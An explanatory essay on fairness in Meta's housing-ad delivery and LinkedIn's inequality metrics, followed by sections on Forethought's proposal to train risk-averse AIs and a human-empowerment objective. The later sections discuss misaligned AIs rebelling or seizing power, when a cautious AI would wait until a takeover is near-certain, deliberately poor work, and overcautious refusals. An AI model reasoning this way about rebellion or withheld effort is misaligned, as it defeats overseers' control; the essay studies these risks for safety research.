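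### How an auction picks an audience

Whenever a space for an advertisement opens on someone's screen, Meta runs an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. As Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains, the one with the greatest total value wins. In simplified form,

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action such as a click. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the viewer is to take that action, and the quality score partly reflects how often people hide the advertisement.

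Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click to advertise an apartment, and Meta predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click. Adding a quality score of 0.05 makes the advertisement worth 0.25 for a woman and 0.15 for a man. If a rival advertisement is worth 0.20 for everybody, women see the landlord's advertisement and men see the rival one, although the landlord asked to reach both.

Rules about targeting can't prevent unequal delivery. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, Meta stopped housing advertisers from choosing their audience by sex or age. Outside researchers then raised the concern that delivery could still favour some groups when an advertiser chose a very broad audience.

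The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, and the court approved a settlement six days later. According to the department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's housing advertising discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied liability. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and gave up a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System, which it launched for US housing advertisements in January 2023.

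### What the settlement calls variance

The settlement's "variance" compares two audiences of the same advertisement. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of it that saw this advertisement. For each group g,

variance = ½ Σ_g |eligible ratio_g − delivery ratio_g|

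The delivery ratio is the group's share of the advertisement's impressions, where an impression is one appearance on one screen. The eligible ratio is the group's share of the eligible audience, with more weight on people who see more advertisements. Meta calculates one variance for sex and another for estimated race or ethnicity, which has four categories (White, Hispanic, African American and other).

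If the eligible audience is half women and women receive 60% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would close the gap, which is why Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) call the measure a shuffle distance in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They use "statistical variance" for variance in the ordinary sense.

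The settlement's variance and ordinary variance can rank deliveries in opposite orders. Suppose women make up 70% of the eligible audience. If they receive 70% of the impressions, the settlement's variance is 0, while the ordinary variance of the two shares, 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.04. If the impressions are split evenly, the ordinary variance is 0 and the settlement's variance is 20%.

The weights in the eligible ratio may carry forward earlier imbalances in delivery, though reports describe those weights differently. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), Guidehouse's first report as the settlement's outside reviewer, describes weighting each user by the number of housing advertisements they saw in the past 30 days. The 2025 audit of the system, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describes a count that includes advertisements of every type.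 If Guidehouse's description is right, and 100 men saw 30 housing advertisements each while 100 women saw 20 each, the target for the next advertisement is 60% men, so the standard for fair delivery includes part of the earlier imbalance.

### From measurement to bid

Users report their own sex, but Meta has to estimate race. It combines surnames and ZIP codes with census statistics to get a probability for each group, and assigns a person to a group if that probability is above 50%. It does this for batches of impressions and adds random noise to each batch's group counts, so that nobody can work out an individual's race from the totals. For one common kind of noise, the standard deviation is

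σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy and more noise. The noise matters less as an advertisement runs. After 100 batches the noise in the total is ten times as large as after one, but there are 100 times as many impressions, so the relative error is a tenth of what it was.

A controller, trained by reinforcement learning on past auctions, then decides whether to raise the advertisement's bid for a particular viewer. It receives a numerical summary of the viewer that omits their recorded sex and race. It is also told which groups the advertisement has under-served so far, but not by how much. Meta trains one controller for sex and another for race, and fixed rules combine their decisions. A separate module sets the size of the change, and in one variant it can also lower bids.

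In the apartment example, multiplying the bid by 1.6 for a male viewer raises the ad's total value to 10 × 1.6 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.21, which beats the rival's 0.20. At the original bid, the ad's total value is only 0.15, so showing it instead of the rival loses 0.05 of value as the auction measures it.

The auction therefore maximises predicted value to advertisers and viewers, while the controller limits the spread of impressions across groups. What the controller learns from is a reward at the end of each training episode:

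reward = (new impressions for under-served groups) − (new impressions for over-served groups)

Thirty new impressions for an under-served group and 20 for an over-served one give a reward of 10. If the under-served group gets only 10 and the over-served one still gets 20, the reward is −10, which is worse than the 0 for showing the advertisement to nobody. In practice an advertiser's budget keeps delivery going, but the reward has no term for the total number of impressions or of people reached.

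### Targets and what the reviewer checked

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is at or below a threshold. The targets rose in three steps during 2023, and the last step applied for the rest of the settlement. The table also shows the results for the first reporting period, from 10 January to 30 April 2023.

| Impressions per advertisement | Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 |
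|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | Sex, up to 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 | Sex, up to 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| At least 300 | Race, up to 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 | Race, up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex, up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
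| More than 1,000 | Race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

Meta met all eight targets for April, though none of those results would have met the December targets. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays and that the Justice Department accepted, recalculated the coverage and got the same figures to a tenth of a percentage point. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, so it could not check the underlying counts.

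To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created data for about 10,000 fictional users and a set of fictional advertisements, which it and Meta both processed. Meta's privacy noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut coverage at the 10% threshold from 96.0% to 85.3%. One advertisement's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data. Noise tends to make two similar distributions look more different, so on average it makes Meta's results look worse.

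The rule for assigning race mattered more. When Guidehouse required a 60% probability instead of 50% to assign a race, coverage at the 10% threshold fell from 96.0% to 59.5%, both without privacy noise. Guidehouse accepted Meta's 50% because published guidance treats anything from 50% to 60% as reasonable. These figures come from invented data, so we can't infer from them how far Meta's real coverage would have fallen, but a choice that both sides regard as technical could decide whether the company complies.

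Meta also met the targets in the second report, the company announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Guidehouse issued three more reports in 2024.

Coverage counts each advertisement equally, however many impressions it has. Imana and colleagues, who carried out the 2025 audit, point out that Meta could therefore meet the targets on small advertisements without limiting variance on the largest ones. They had no housing data to test this, so they used 32,867 political advertisements from 2024 with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. A target of 81% leaves 19% of advertisements outside the limit. If those were the largest 19% in this sample, they would account for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this, but it would not be visible from a coverage figure alone. Coverage also doesn't distinguish an advertisement with a variance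 of 11% from one with a variance of 60%.

### More for some or less for others

Imana and colleagues ran 36 paired tests, each running the same advertisement once with the system and once without. They switched the system on by labelling one copy as housing. The six advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The auditors drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex, and arranged these audiences by location so that they could infer viewers' race from Meta's reports.

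The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. The variance for sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system, so there was little to correct. But the auditors could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the copies that ran with the system. Delivery ratios that are close to each other will also be close to their average, even if that average is far from the true eligible ratio. The test is therefore better evidence that the system makes delivery consistent than that it makes delivery match the eligible audience.

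The figures for reach don't depend on that estimate. With the system on, each advertisement reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Because the budget was fixed, these figures largely measure the same effect. The two copies ran on separate audiences to stop them bidding against each other. Competition from other advertisers may therefore have differed between the audiences, though the auditors repeated each test on three random samples.

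They broke down the change by group for the hair product, which Meta delivered mostly to Black users and to women when the system was off. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the advertisement, so the gap narrowed without either group gaining. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it and the other did not gain a corresponding amount. For this advertisement, the gaps narrowed mainly because Meta delivered less to the groups that had been getting more. Six comparisons with one hair product can't establish how often this happens with housing, but the settlement permits it. Earlier simulations by Baumann and colleagues had found the same risk when no rule stops the total number of impressions from falling, and Imana and colleagues recommend adding such a rule.

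A floor on impressions could be met even if an advertisement reached few people in one group, because one person can account for many impressions. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, each sex has half the impressions. If the eligible audience is also evenly split, the variance is zero. The auditors would instead measure the number of people reached in each group.

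They also tried a simpler method, which splits the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, it reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. As in the tax simulation, how much a fairer result reduces the total depends on the method as well as the goal. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and someone must sort individuals by race and sex, which Meta designed its controller to avoid. Housing advertisers may not target by sex, so Meta would have to split the campaigns for them.

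### When the targets no longer bind

The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight would last through 27 June 2026. There appears to be no public announcement that the parties extended it or that Meta switched the system off. After that date, Austin's page about the system had no update later than December 2023. Meta's promise to meet the coverage targets lasted only until the settlement ended, so without an extension, the company may now run the system with looser limits or not at all.

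The audit offers a hint of what looser limits could mean. In 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, where the settlement's targets don't apply. Imana and colleagues ran the hair advertisement under each label, on three audiences:

| Label | Share of Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| None (system off) | 60–65% |

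The auditors put the eligible share at 42%. Under the voluntary labels, the variance stayed above 10%, and delivery was closer to the result with no system than to the housing result. This evidence again comes from a single product, but it suggests that the legal targets made a difference, and that readers can tell little from a system's name about how strictly a company runs it.

### One quantity at LinkedIn

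The professional network LinkedIn tried a form of oversight that tracks both the total and the spread of the same quantity. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company added the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality, to its A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a new feature and another group doesn't. Such tests usually compare averages, which don't show how a gain is distributed. If ten users each visit once a day and a feature raises the average to two visits, all ten may now visit twice, or four may visit 4.7 times while the other six drop to 0.2.

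The researchers calculated the index for each group of users and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. Following Atkinson, they valued each result at its total multiplied by one minus the index.

With inequality aversion set at ½, the value for the ten users is 10 before the change, 20 if everyone's visits double, and 12.9 if the gains go to four of them. Concentrating the gains raises the inequality index from 0 to 0.36, but the value is still higher than with no change. An overseer who looked only at inequality would reject that outcome, and one who looked only at the average would not notice that six users had almost stopped visiting.

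To choose the level of inequality aversion, LinkedIn's researchers ask decision-makers about an imaginary company that expects a million visits a week, 95% of them from the more active half of its users. They ask for the lowest weekly total the decision-maker would accept to bring that share down to 70%. An answer of 900,000 corresponds to an inequality aversion of about 0.22, and an answer of about 749,000 corresponds to ½. A manager can answer this question more easily than choose an abstract parameter, but the answer is still one person's opinion.

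Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest treating a 0.01 rise in the index as a reason to give up 1% of visits rather than launch the feature. This is accurate only when inequality is low. If the index rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the value falls from 60% to 59% of the total, which is equivalent to losing 1.7% of visits.

A feature offered only to some users can reduce inequality among them while increasing it across the whole site. Suppose four people visit 1, 1, 8 and 10 times, and a feature aimed at the two most active raises the third person's visits from 8 to 10. Inequality between those two disappears, but the index across all four rises from 0.20 to 0.21. The company therefore also estimated each experiment's effect on the whole site. After a year and thousands of experiments, the researchers reported that features with no effect on the average often affected some users, and that changes in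 inequality were often unintended.

Applied to advertisements, this method would detect the levelling down that the settlement permits. Suppose an advertisement reaches 600 men and 400 women, once each, from an audience split evenly between the sexes, and a change then cuts the number of men reached to 400. The total falls from 1,000 to 800, and the method's value, with inequality aversion at ½ and the two sexes as the units, falls from 990 to 800. The settlement's variance would suggest complete success, because it falls from 10% to zero.

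LinkedIn's index has the opposite weakness, since it does not depend on who holds which amount. If an apartment advertisement reaches 1,000 men instead of 500 men and 500 women, the same number of people see it once and the same number never see it, so the index over individuals does not change, but the settlement's variance rises from zero to 50%. Saint-Jacques and colleagues present their method as a complement to checks on protected groups. They write that it is likely to detect a feature that widens the gap between any two classes of users, including classes nobody thought to monitor, such as people with few professional contacts. But the index may stay the same if differences within the classes shrink while the gap between them widens.

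The index also measures visits, which may not benefit the visitor. LinkedIn reviewed itself, choosing both the quantity to measure and the level of inequality aversion, and had no outside limit to meet. Meta's limits were published and a court could enforce them, but Guidehouse received no information about costs, and its data counted impressions rather than people. Guidehouse could therefore have confirmed that Meta met every coverage target even if each advertisement reached fewer people than before.

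## AI agents trained to be averse to risk

The formulas for aversion to inequality between people can also describe aversion to risk, with probabilities in place of population shares. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes one of these formulas as a safety measure. If developers train AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, an AI that turns out to have harmful goals should prefer a small, likely payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

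### Paying an AI not to rebel

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Thornley and MacAskill imagine one that wants only to make paperclips. Developers would shut it down or retrain it as soon as it started making them, so it has little to lose by rebelling. If they paid it for its work and let it spend the money on paperclips, subject to some vetting, it would risk losing that income if it rebelled.

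Paying an AI not to rebel would be very expensive if the AI maximises its expected resources. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it all the resources in the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Even a guaranteed payment would have to exceed half the universe's resources. If the AI thought there was only a 51% chance that the developers would pay, the offer would have to exceed 98% of those resources, because 0.5/0.51 is about 0.98.

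The proposal is to train AIs towards this utility function instead:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α is its risk aversion. This α corresponds to κ in the Kolm–Pollak formula and is different from the α of the power family. With α at 0.01, utility is 0 at zero wealth, 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $394, and it never exceeds 1.

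A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is therefore worth at most 0.5 to this AI, however large the prize. A 51% chance of a payment x is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. At Forethought's figure of $394, cooperating is worth 0.5001. More generally, if the AI expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability q, the payment has to exceed

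x = (1/α) ln(p / (p − q))

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 60% | 50% | $179 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 98% | 99% | no amount is enough |

If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has a present value of $394. For an AI that works around the clock, this wage is roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charge for their best models' output. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, to leave a margin for error and because they think future AIs may have interests that matter morally.

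### Why the exponential function

Any concave utility function makes an agent averse to risk, but most would not make the deal cheap. In the same example, an agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth would want 96% of the fortune, because 0.51√x exceeds 0.5√W only if x is above 0.96W. The exponential function makes the deal cheap because it has an upper bound.

Exponential utility also makes an agent's choices independent of its existing wealth, because adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged, as with the Kolm–Pollak formula. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. A square-root agent with no money prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, but takes the coin flip once it has $10,000. An exponential agent with α at 0.01 takes the $40 in both cases.

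Forethought sees two advantages in this. An AI would not become more willing to gamble on a rebellion as its savings grew, and trainers could tell which choice was correct without knowing how much money the AI had, what it expected to earn, or whether it counted the income of its other copies as its own.

Thornley and MacAskill also argue that a sophisticated AI would have no obvious reason to abandon these preferences. An exponential agent maximises expected utility, so no series of trades that it would accept is certain to leave it poorer. It also judges a gamble the same way however many times the gamble is offered. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent finds just as good, and it corresponds to the equally distributed equivalent of an income distribution. For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, it is about $38, so the agent refuses to pay $39 for a ticket.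 Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up, so the agent considers a thousand tickets at that price a thousand times as bad as one.

But a thousand tickets at $39 each would make an average profit of $11,000, with a negligible chance of a loss. Thornley and MacAskill grant that preferences like these seem unwise. They show that nobody could exploit an AI for having them, but an intelligent AI might still find them absurd and want different ones.

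### Choosing the level of risk aversion

An AI that is too risk-averse may steal. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. Above an α of about 0.072, the AI steals, because $10 gives it more than half of its maximum possible utility.

A much lower α can still prevent a rebellion, but the AI must be paid more. With α at 0.000001, the AI is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it is nearly risk-neutral about everyday sums. In the original example, it would need about $3.94 million to cooperate, or a wage of around $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that this could be affordable if the AI's work is worth far more. A wide range of α values therefore works, which matters because developers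 can't set an AI's preferences precisely.

### An agent that penalises variance

A simpler way to make an agent cautious is to have it maximise mean wealth minus a multiple of the variance. For normally distributed wealth, this gives exactly the same choices as the exponential function. The certainty equivalent of an exponential agent is

CE = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αw)]

where E is the average over outcomes. (SoftMin applies the same formula to reward signals.) If wealth is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−αw) is exp(−αμ + α²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −α leaves

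CE = μ − (α/2)σ²

With α at 0.01, the matching penalty is 0.005 times the variance.

The two agents make different choices about a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000, whose payoff is far from normally distributed. The ticket's mean is $10 and its variance is 9,900, so the variance agent scores it at 10 − 49.5 = −39.5 and refuses it. The exponential agent values it at about $1 and accepts. As with welfare, a variance penalty can make a possible gain lower the score.

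This would also complicate any deal with a misaligned AI. The table shows what each agent thinks a 51% chance of payment is worth:

| Payment offered | Exponential agent, α = 0.01 | Variance agent, penalty 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38.9 | $38.5 |
| $200 | $58.2 | $52.0 |
| $394 | $69.3 | $7.0 |
| $1,000 | $71.3 | −$739.5 |

The exponential agent values a rebellion with a 50% chance of success at no more than $69.3, just below the value it places on the $394 offer. The variance agent considers offers above about $408 worse than nothing, so overpaying as a margin for error would backfire unless the AI was nearly certain to be paid. But the variance agent is even more reluctant to rebel. It would turn down a 99% chance of any fortune above $20,000, while an exponential agent would take that chance if the offered payment was less likely to arrive.

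### Variance over a series of decisions

Variance causes another problem when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected return, where the return is the total reward. An algorithm can calculate this by working backwards, because the expected return from a situation is the next reward plus the average expected return from the situations that may follow. The rule for variance is more complicated. The variance of the return is the average variance that remains after the next step, plus the variance in expected return across the situations that step might lead to. The best choice in one situation can therefore depend on what would have happened in another.

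Suppose an agent gets $100 if a coin lands heads, and chooses between a sure $100 and a sure $600 if it lands tails. The agent scores each plan by its mean minus 0.005 times its variance. Planning to take the $600 gives a mean of 350 and a variance of 62,500, for a score of 37.5, while planning to take the $100 scores 100. But if the coin lands tails, no uncertainty remains, so the agent takes the $600. Before the flip, it would therefore pay up to $62.50 to have the $600 option removed. An agent with exponential utility would plan to take the $600 and follow that plan.

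Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2011 that finding the policy with the highest mean return under a limit on the return's variance is NP-hard in general, even over a fixed number of steps. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time. They also showed that an agent can sometimes do better by remembering its past rewards or choosing at random. Neither helps when only the mean matters and the agent can see its current situation.

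Exponential utility avoids much of this difficulty because the exponential of a sum is a product. Rewards already earned multiply the value of every remaining option by the same factor, so the agent can ignore them. But the values can become large enough to cause numerical problems. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, prefer a variance penalty partly for this reason and partly because engineers find its weight easier to interpret.

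In an actor-critic method, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their expected return. Earlier methods add a second critic to learn the variance of the return, but its errors can mislead the actor. Panda and colleagues instead measure how much the first critic's estimates fluctuate. One version measures how far each estimate has varied around its average during training. The other trains several sets of estimates, each on a random half of the experience, and measures how much they differ.

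In simulated environments, the variance of returns after training was up to 83% lower. The researchers also simulated a process for making superconductors, where product quality depends on how much current the material can carry. One version of the method reduced the variability of that current by 74% and the standard deviation of the return by 63%. These figures don't include the reduction in mean return, which the researchers examine separately by comparing mean and variance at a range of penalty weights. That comparison is essential because a controller could eliminate the variability completely by stopping production.

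The method's penalty also differs from the variance of the total return. An estimate may fluctuate because the critic is still learning, even if the outcome is certain. The method also applies the penalty again at every future step, which lets it work backwards from later steps but changes the objective. The proof that training converges requires the variance estimates to be bounded but not accurate, so the evidence that the method reduces risk comes from the experiments.

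### Paying AIs during training

Developers could train an AI towards exponential utility by offering it choices between small lotteries, such as $4 for sure or a coin flip for $10. They would reward the choice with the higher utility, pay out the result, and let the AI spend the money. Forethought's more ambitious method adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning. Whenever the AI earns a reward, developers also pay it enough money to raise its utility by a fixed amount β per unit of reward.

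If the AI starts with nothing and does not discount the future, a total reward of G gives it a wealth of

w = −(1/α) ln(1 − βG)

With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the AI receives $10.54 with the first unit of reward, $11.78 with the second and $13.35 with the third. Suppose it can follow a safe strategy that earns 5 units of reward or a risky one that earns either 1 or 8 with equal probability. The safe strategy pays $69, and the risky one pays $11 or $161, for an average of $86. An AI that maximised expected money would choose the risky strategy, but training would discourage that choice because the strategy's average reward is 4.5, less than the 5 from the safe one.

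A weakness is that an AI could ignore the money, maximise reward, and do equally well in training, so it would learn nothing from the payments about how to value money. The payments also can't reveal an AI's attitude to risk on pass-or-fail tasks, because every AI that wants money prefers the higher chance of passing. Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting AIs bet on their own success on these tasks.

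### Whether caution at low stakes carries over

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution extends to large ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used hypothetical choices to test whether it does. They trained small language models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The table shows how often their main model, Qwen3-8B, chose the safer option that stood for cooperation at these astronomical stakes.

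| Training method | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, including ties between options | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity while it answers | 39% |

The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in one model each from the Gemma and Llama families. They also trained a reward model to judge reasoning. It scored suitably cautious reasoning above reckless or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs, so recognising the right degree of caution seems much easier than acting on it.

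A rise from 2% to 70% is large, but Zhang and colleagues say that the models are not yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe. If an AI had ten independent opportunities to rebel and a 70% chance of cooperating each time, it would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating on all ten.

Large stakes also make the questions simpler in one respect. In a test question at lower stakes, a model with $70,000 in the bank must choose between an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000, and it loses everything if the gamble fails. With α at 0.01, the two prizes are worth almost the same, so the right choice is the first gamble, which is less likely to lose everything. A model could get such questions right by always picking the gamble with the lower chance of loss, without learning how averse to risk it should be.

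*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) includes tests that can detect this shortcut. The researchers trained four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family. They wrote a "constitution", a short first-person description of a cautious character, instead of showing the models correct answers. They gave the constitution to one copy of each model and trained a second copy to respond the same way without it. The 960 practice situations covered decisions in areas such as personal finance and research planning, but not the menus of numerical gambles later used as a test.

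The researchers tried 12 versions of the constitution. On all four models, describing the model's character ("I am risk-averse") worked better than giving the model procedures to follow. Adding more worked examples usually made the results worse. The Gemma models learned to match the copy that could read the constitution, though they improved little over about the first two million tokens of training. The Qwen models improved early, then levelled off well below that standard.

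The ranking changed when the researchers altered the test format, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on numerical gambles, using three of Zhang and colleagues' methods, did so 46% to 57% of the time. On the Gemma models, the same three methods matched or beat character training. The comparison also favours character training because it uses the best of 12 constitutions, and each test had only 64 to 70 questions.

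Some models became too cautious, and the largest Gemma model was overcautious on every question where the correct choice depended on the exact level of risk aversion. When models could divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, those trained on gambles often put all of it into the gamble. Neither group had fully learned the intended utility function. General knowledge hardly changed, and average scores on one standard test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores.

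All four models also expressed a stronger preference for immediate reward after character training. This could make some of Forethought's deals more expensive. For a payment in five years to be worth $393 to an AI today, developers would have to offer about $633 if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, but almost $3,000 if it discounts at 50%. Thornley is an author of both training papers, so independent replications would be useful, particularly with larger models and real money.

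### AIs that expect to win

The deal fails if an AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but expect less powerful AIs to come first, perhaps as earlier stages in the training of the same system. These AIs couldn't be sure of winning, because any apparent opportunity might be a test. Developers could pay them to reveal their goals, find security flaws and help make later AIs safe. Developers can also promise payments this small more credibly, because they can build a long record of making them.

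But a cautious AI might collect its wages until it was nearly certain that a rebellion would succeed. If it was sure of keeping $800, for example, its utility would be 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. Its caution would prevent early, poorly planned attempts but not a late one, so the proposal depends on developers making good use of the delay.

Some critics would prefer AIs to make those early attempts, because a failed takeover would be clearer evidence of danger than a deal. But AIs would attempt a takeover only if they had some chance of success, so one of them might succeed. Developers could get evidence more safely by giving a cautious AI some money to donate to a charity and checking whether the AI spends it on something else.

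### Whether cautious AIs would be useful

An AI that avoids risk with its own money might also do so with its employer's. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge fund trader, who may be cautious with personal savings but whose pay encourages bolder decisions with the fund's money. Similarly, an AI with exponential utility will maximise expected profit if its pay increases with its employer's profit so that its utility rises in proportion to that profit.

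Another concern is that an AI that values extra dollars less as it gets richer will stop working hard. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the utility function describes only how an AI chooses between gambles, not how hard it will work for a dollar. People may work less as they get richer because they dislike effort, but developers might be able to train AIs not to be averse to effort.

Risk aversion could even make a misaligned AI more useful, because developers would need to pay it less to keep it from deliberately doing bad work. Suppose that proving a mathematical result would help developers control the AI, lowering its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return for the proof, whereas the risk-averse AI would do the work for about $2.

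This works only if developers can recognise a correct result. In alignment research, which aims to give AIs the goals their developers intend, a plan can look sound and still fail. Critics argue that developers who pay for good work will get work only as good as they can measure. Forethought suggests detailed audits, having a second AI criticise the work, and delaying payment until people can judge it. A cautious AI has less reason to cheat, because a successful takeover is worth little more to it than a modest salary. But it must believe that the developers will eventually recognise good work and still be able and willing to pay. Thornley and MacAskill admit that an AI might doubt this if it expects society to change radically in the meantime.

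### Conflicts with other goals

The exponential function has an upper bound but no lower bound, so a large loss can outweigh any gain even when the loss is very unlikely. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones, with α at 0.01 per paperclip. It would refuse a gamble with a one-in-100-million chance of producing 2,000 red paperclips, no matter how many blue ones the gamble would almost certainly produce. Multiplying that chance by exp(20), or about 485 million, gives an expected loss of about 4.85, while the possible gain is at most 1.

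The same calculation could be dangerous in an AI that cares only about human welfare. It might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse future. Forethought argues that paying the AI would often keep it obedient, because it could spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. The AI would care most about the chance of a catastrophe in which it has no money to help. If it expects to be paid in 90% of catastrophes, it will tolerate an instruction that makes catastrophe ten times as likely, because the chance of a catastrophe in which it is unpaid stays the same. To tolerate a thousandfold increase, it would need to expect payment in at least 99.9% of catastrophes.

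Thornley and MacAskill concede that this does not fully solve the problem, and they advise against combining exponential utility with the unconstrained aim of maximising welfare. They think exponential utility better suits an AI that follows instructions within fixed rules, which is closer to what leading companies are trying to build.

Critics see a broader conflict, because an AI that runs a large company or helps negotiate a slowdown in AI development has to put resources at risk. Thornley and MacAskill intend the aversion to cover only resources under the AI's own control, and to serve as a backup in case developers fail to give the AI good goals. The training experiments suggest that the aversion may be hard to confine to those resources, since in both studies the caution spread to some extent to decisions about a user's money and about saving lives. An AI that was equally averse to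 risk in lives, at 0.01 per life, would rather save 40 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 100 or none, even though the gamble would save 50 on average.

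## An objective that spreads power among people

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that is cautious with other people's power, rather than with its own money like Forethought's risk-averse AI. It would try to increase what people are able to do, giving the most weight to those who can do the least. It would not need to know what anybody wants, because the objective counts the goals people could reach if they tried. The maximising is "soft", meaning that the AI picks better-scoring actions more often but not always, in case its measure of power misses something important. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derived most of the formula from axioms and added a parameter for uncertainty.

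### Counting the goals a person can reach

A goal is any set of situations that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal, the AI estimates C, the chance that the person would reach it by trying, given how other people and the AI itself are likely to behave. The person's effective number of options, X, and their power in bits, I, are

X = Σ C^ζ
I = log₂ X

where the sum covers all the person's possible goals. Somebody who can reliably choose among eight outcomes has 3 bits of power.

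The exponent ζ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1² + 1² = 2 options, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, counts as 4 × (½)² = 1 option, or 0 bits. Because ζ is above 1, power rises if a likely goal becomes more likely while an unlikely one becomes less likely by the same amount. The formula thus favours unequal probabilities across one person's goals, although it favours equal power across people.

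Human error limits how many options are worth having. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option that suits their goal as any one of the others. With ζ at 2, a menu of 5 options gives them 1.8 bits of power and a menu of 19 gives 2.4, but a menu of 100 gives only 1.5 because they often pick the wrong one. The AI would therefore offer about 19. Empowerment, an older measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, ignores such mistakes, so an AI that maximised it would offer as many options as it could.

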